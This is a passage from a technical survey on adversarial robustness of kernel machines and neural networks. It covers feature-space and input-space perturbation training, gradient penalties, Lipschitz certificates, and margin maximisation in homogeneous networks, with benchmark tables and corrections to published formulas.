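Their table of matching radii has an error in the Gaussian kernel formula, which gives an input radius of √(log(2/(2 - r))/γ) for a feature radius of r. The derivation omits a square root in the feature distance, and the correct formula has r² in place of r. For r = 0.1 and γ = 1, the published formula gives 0.226, about three times the correct value of 0.071. The error doesn't affect their general theorem because its guarantee is stated in terms of the feature distance.

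They tested the method on Abalone, a data set for predicting the age of shellfish. The table gives R², the share of variance that the predictions explain. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | l2 attack of 0.1 | l-infinity attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, tuned by cross-validation | 0.57 | 0.26 | -0.16 |
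| Feature perturbations, radius proportional to 1/√N | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbations, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, l2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | -0.14 |
| Input perturbations, l-infinity | 0.57 | 0.27 | -0.11 |

Surprisingly, training on feature perturbations protected better against input attacks than training on input perturbations. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this is because the feature version is easier to optimise. This is plausible, since an exact solution of the input version would minimise the worst-case training loss at its training radius. The comparison may also have favoured the feature version, because the paper gives the training radius of the input version as 0.05 in the text but 0.1 in the table.

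Ribeiro and colleagues prove that with a radius proportional to 1/√N, the bound on their method's error is of the same order as the bound for kernel ridge regression with a penalty tuned to the noise level, although their method can be used without knowing that level. They leave the extension to classification for future work.

### Penalising the gradient of a kernel classifier

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, consider the feature-space bound often too conservative and work with input attacks directly. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the score with respect to the input. For a small perturbation, the logistic loss rises by about ε||∇f(x)||_* times the steepness of the loss. They replace the steepness with its upper limit of 1, which gives a convex training problem for an l-infinity attack:

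minimise Σ_i [log(1 + exp(-m_i)) + ε||∇f(x_i)||_1] + (λ/2)||f||_H².

For a linear classifier, ∇f(x) is w everywhere, and the middle term becomes ε||w||_1 per example. The method therefore generalises the ordinary norm penalty rather than robust logistic regression, and like that penalty it applies at full strength even to examples with large margins. With a non-linear kernel, it may understate the worst case because it ignores changes in the gradient within the ball. The solution needs d + 1 coefficients per training example instead of one, where d is the number of input features. The theory also requires a twice-differentiable loss, which excludes the hinge.

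They also test kernel classifiers without adversarial training. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, they report these accuracies under an l-infinity attack of 40/255, about 0.16 of the pixel range.

| Classifier | Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | Standard | 73.4% |
| LeNet | Adversarial | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network | Adversarial | 20.1% |
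| Gaussian kernel SVM | Standard | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | Standard | 12.5% |

The 57-point difference between logistic regression and the SVM cannot be attributed to their losses alone. Yadav and colleagues tuned the kernel's length scale for both models, but tuned the learning rate only for logistic regression and the penalty only for the SVM. They selected each model for accuracy on unmodified images, where logistic regression was among the least accurate. They also acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overstate the robustness of kernel methods.

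The kernel classifiers' advantage shrank on harder images. They beat fully connected networks on four of five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, by up to 4%. Yadav and colleagues also found that a shorter length scale (a larger γ) increased robustness. From the feature radius alone, one would expect the opposite, but the length scale also changes the margins and the norm of the trained classifier.

### Neural networks and the local gradient

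The last layer of a neural network is usually linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, so the closed form still holds for perturbations of those features. Shen and colleagues use it to protect against variation within groups of examples. They learn a separate radius for each group from validation data.

A network can weaken this protection by rescaling its features, which a fixed kernel cannot do. If the earlier layers double every feature and the last layer halves its weights, the scores stay the same but the loss of margin, ε||w||_*, is halved. The classifier appears twice as robust to feature perturbations, but its response to input attacks has not changed. Shen and colleagues also penalise the size of the earlier layers' parameters, which discourages this rescaling.

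For input attacks, the simplest substitute for w is the gradient of the score. Near x, a network behaves approximately like a linear classifier with weights ∇f(x), so its margin under attack is about

m - ε||∇f(x)||_*.

*Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) used this approximation to connect adversarial training with robust optimisation. In each round, its algorithm takes one step to change each input so that the loss rises, and one step to change the network's parameters so that the loss falls. The input steps are the same as in the linear theory, with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in place of w. Later work replaced the single input step with many small ones, because the gradient changes as the input changes.

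The local gradient can be badly misleading, as two networks with a single input show. Both have margin 1 at x = 0, where the label is +1.

| Score | Distance predicted by the gradient at 0 | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 - 5x | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 - 10 max(0, x - 0.1) | Infinite | 0.2 |
| 1 - 5x + 5 max(0, x - 0.1) | 0.2 | Infinite |

The prediction is exact for the linear classifier in the first row. In the second row, the score is flat at 0 and begins to fall only beyond 0.1, so the gradient there does not indicate the later drop. In the third row, the score stops falling at 0.5.

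If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of l2 distance, the approximation's error is at most βε²/2. With a margin of 1, a gradient of length 2 and β = 10, the predicted margin at ε = 0.1 is 0.8, with an error of at most 0.05. At ε = 0.4, the predicted margin is 0.2, but the error can be as large as 0.8, so the sign is uncertain.

Penalising the gradient at the training inputs can therefore produce scores that are flat at those inputs and steep nearby. Uninformative gradients also make gradient-based attacks fail, which is called gradient masking. Yadav and colleagues found gradient masking in classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features. An attack that estimated gradients from the classifier's outputs reduced accuracy far more than attacks that used the exact gradient.

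### Certificates from Lipschitz bounds

A guarantee requires a bound on the gradient throughout the ball. Let K(R) be the largest value of ||∇f||_* within distance R of x. No perturbation of size ε ≤ R can lower the margin by more than εK(R), so the prediction is safe up to

max over R > 0 of min(R, m / K(R)).

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived this certificate, using differences between class scores instead of the margin when there are several classes. They also bounded K(R) for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. For a linear classifier, K(R) is ||w||_* for every R, and the certificate equals the geometric margin. For a network, the certificate is only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. It is 0.1 in the second row of the table above, where the true distance is 0.2, and 0.2 in the third row, where no attack exists.

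For the Gaussian kernel, the feature radius is at most ε√(2γ), so the l2 norm of the score's gradient is at most √(2γ)||w||_H everywhere. A norm penalty on a kernel machine therefore lowers a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the score can change.

For a deep network, multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors gives a bound that holds for every input but can be very loose. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their largest stretching factors is 4, but together the layers leave every input unchanged. In 2015, Shaham and colleagues mentioned a proposal to penalise each layer's stretching factor but knew of no experiments with it.

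In 2026, Yadav and colleagues still described certification as hard for neural networks. They estimated distances to the decision boundary by searching for the smallest successful attack. On 388 clothing images that every model classified correctly, kernel logistic regression typically withstood larger perturbations than adversarially trained networks did. Unlike a certificate, which gives a lower bound on the distance, this search gives an upper bound, so a stronger attack could change the ranking.

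### Training for distance in the input space

Training can also directly increase the distance from the inputs to a network's decision boundary. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed et al., 2018) applies a hinge to the approximate distance m/||∇f(x)||_* and extends the idea to distances in the hidden layers. Like the geometric margin, this distance does not change when all scores are multiplied by a constant. However, the training objective is not convex like the SVM's, even for a linear classifier, because the distance is a ratio. The method also inherits the errors of the local gradient.

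Ding and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, avoid relying on the gradient at x. Their method searches for the smallest perturbation δ that reaches the boundary and reduces the loss at x + δ. If a parameter θ changes slightly, the distance to the boundary changes at the rate

(rate of change of y f(x + δ) with θ) / ||∇f(x + δ)||_*,

where the gradient is not zero and the nearest boundary point is unique. Raising the score of the correct class at the nearest boundary point therefore moves the boundary away from x. For a linear classifier, this expression is the exact gradient of the geometric margin.

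Each correctly classified example gets its own radius, which grows with its distance from the decision boundary. A fixed ε can be too large for examples near the boundary, which is how robust linear classifiers end up with w = 0. The linear theory's guarantee does not hold for neural networks, because a search through a network may miss the nearest boundary point.

### Margins in homogeneous networks

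The link between gradient descent and maximum margins partly holds for homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its parameters θ by a positive constant a multiplies every score by a^L. Networks with L layers, no intercepts and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have this property.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study standard training with the logistic or cross-entropy loss. Once the loss falls below a certain threshold, a smoothed version of the smallest margin divided by ||θ||_2^L keeps rising. In the limit, training approaches a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of

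minimise ½||θ||_2² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the hard-margin SVM with a network in place of the linear score. The linear problem is convex, so those conditions identify the best solution, but for a network they may hold at a point far from the best. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) also stresses that, with a network, the margin is relative to the size of the parameters rather than the size of the function they compute.

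A large margin of this kind still gives some robustness. In a ReLU network with L layers and no intercepts, the product of the layers' stretching factors is at most (||θ||_2/√L)^L, so the l2 distance from a correctly classified input to the boundary is at least

m (√L / ||θ||_2)^L.

This is the exact geometric margin when L = 1 and a lower bound on it, often a loose one, when there are more layers. Lyu and Li suggest that training longer may improve robustness by increasing the normalised margin.

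Adversarial training fits the same framework because multiplying θ by a positive constant multiplies the scores of all inputs in the ball by the same factor, so the worst perturbation stays the same and the robust margin is also homogeneous of degree L. Lv and Zhu (2022) proved that adversarial training of such networks tends towards a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the largest margin on the perturbed examples, and Lyu and Zhu (2025) extended the analysis. According to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, both papers assume step sizes that shrink exponentially with the dimension. Its theorem for constant step sizes covers only linear classifiers.

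The optimiser determines which norm of the parameters measures the margin. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) analyses steepest descent in homogeneous networks, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies Adam and Muon, which are both common in practice. Both papers cite evidence that Adam behaves like sign gradient descent for linear classifiers. The 2024 paper calls the result an l1 margin, after the norm of the inputs, and the 2026 paper calls it an l-infinity margin, after the norm of the weights. Under either name, the classifier is suited to l1 attacks rather than l-infinity attacks.

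Networks with intercepts or skip connections are generally not homogeneous. The 2022 survey described their implicit bias as poorly understood, and later results cover only some of them.

Experiments suggest that adversarial training of networks also proceeds differently from standard training. With a step size of η, gradient descent on a quadratic function is stable only if the curvature is below 2/η. In standard training, the largest curvature of a network's loss typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* reports that in adversarial training the largest curvature rises at first, then oscillates and declines to well below 2/η, across several architectures, data sets and attacks. The measurements hold the adversarial examples fixed, so they leave out any curvature that comes from the attacker's response to a change in the parameters.
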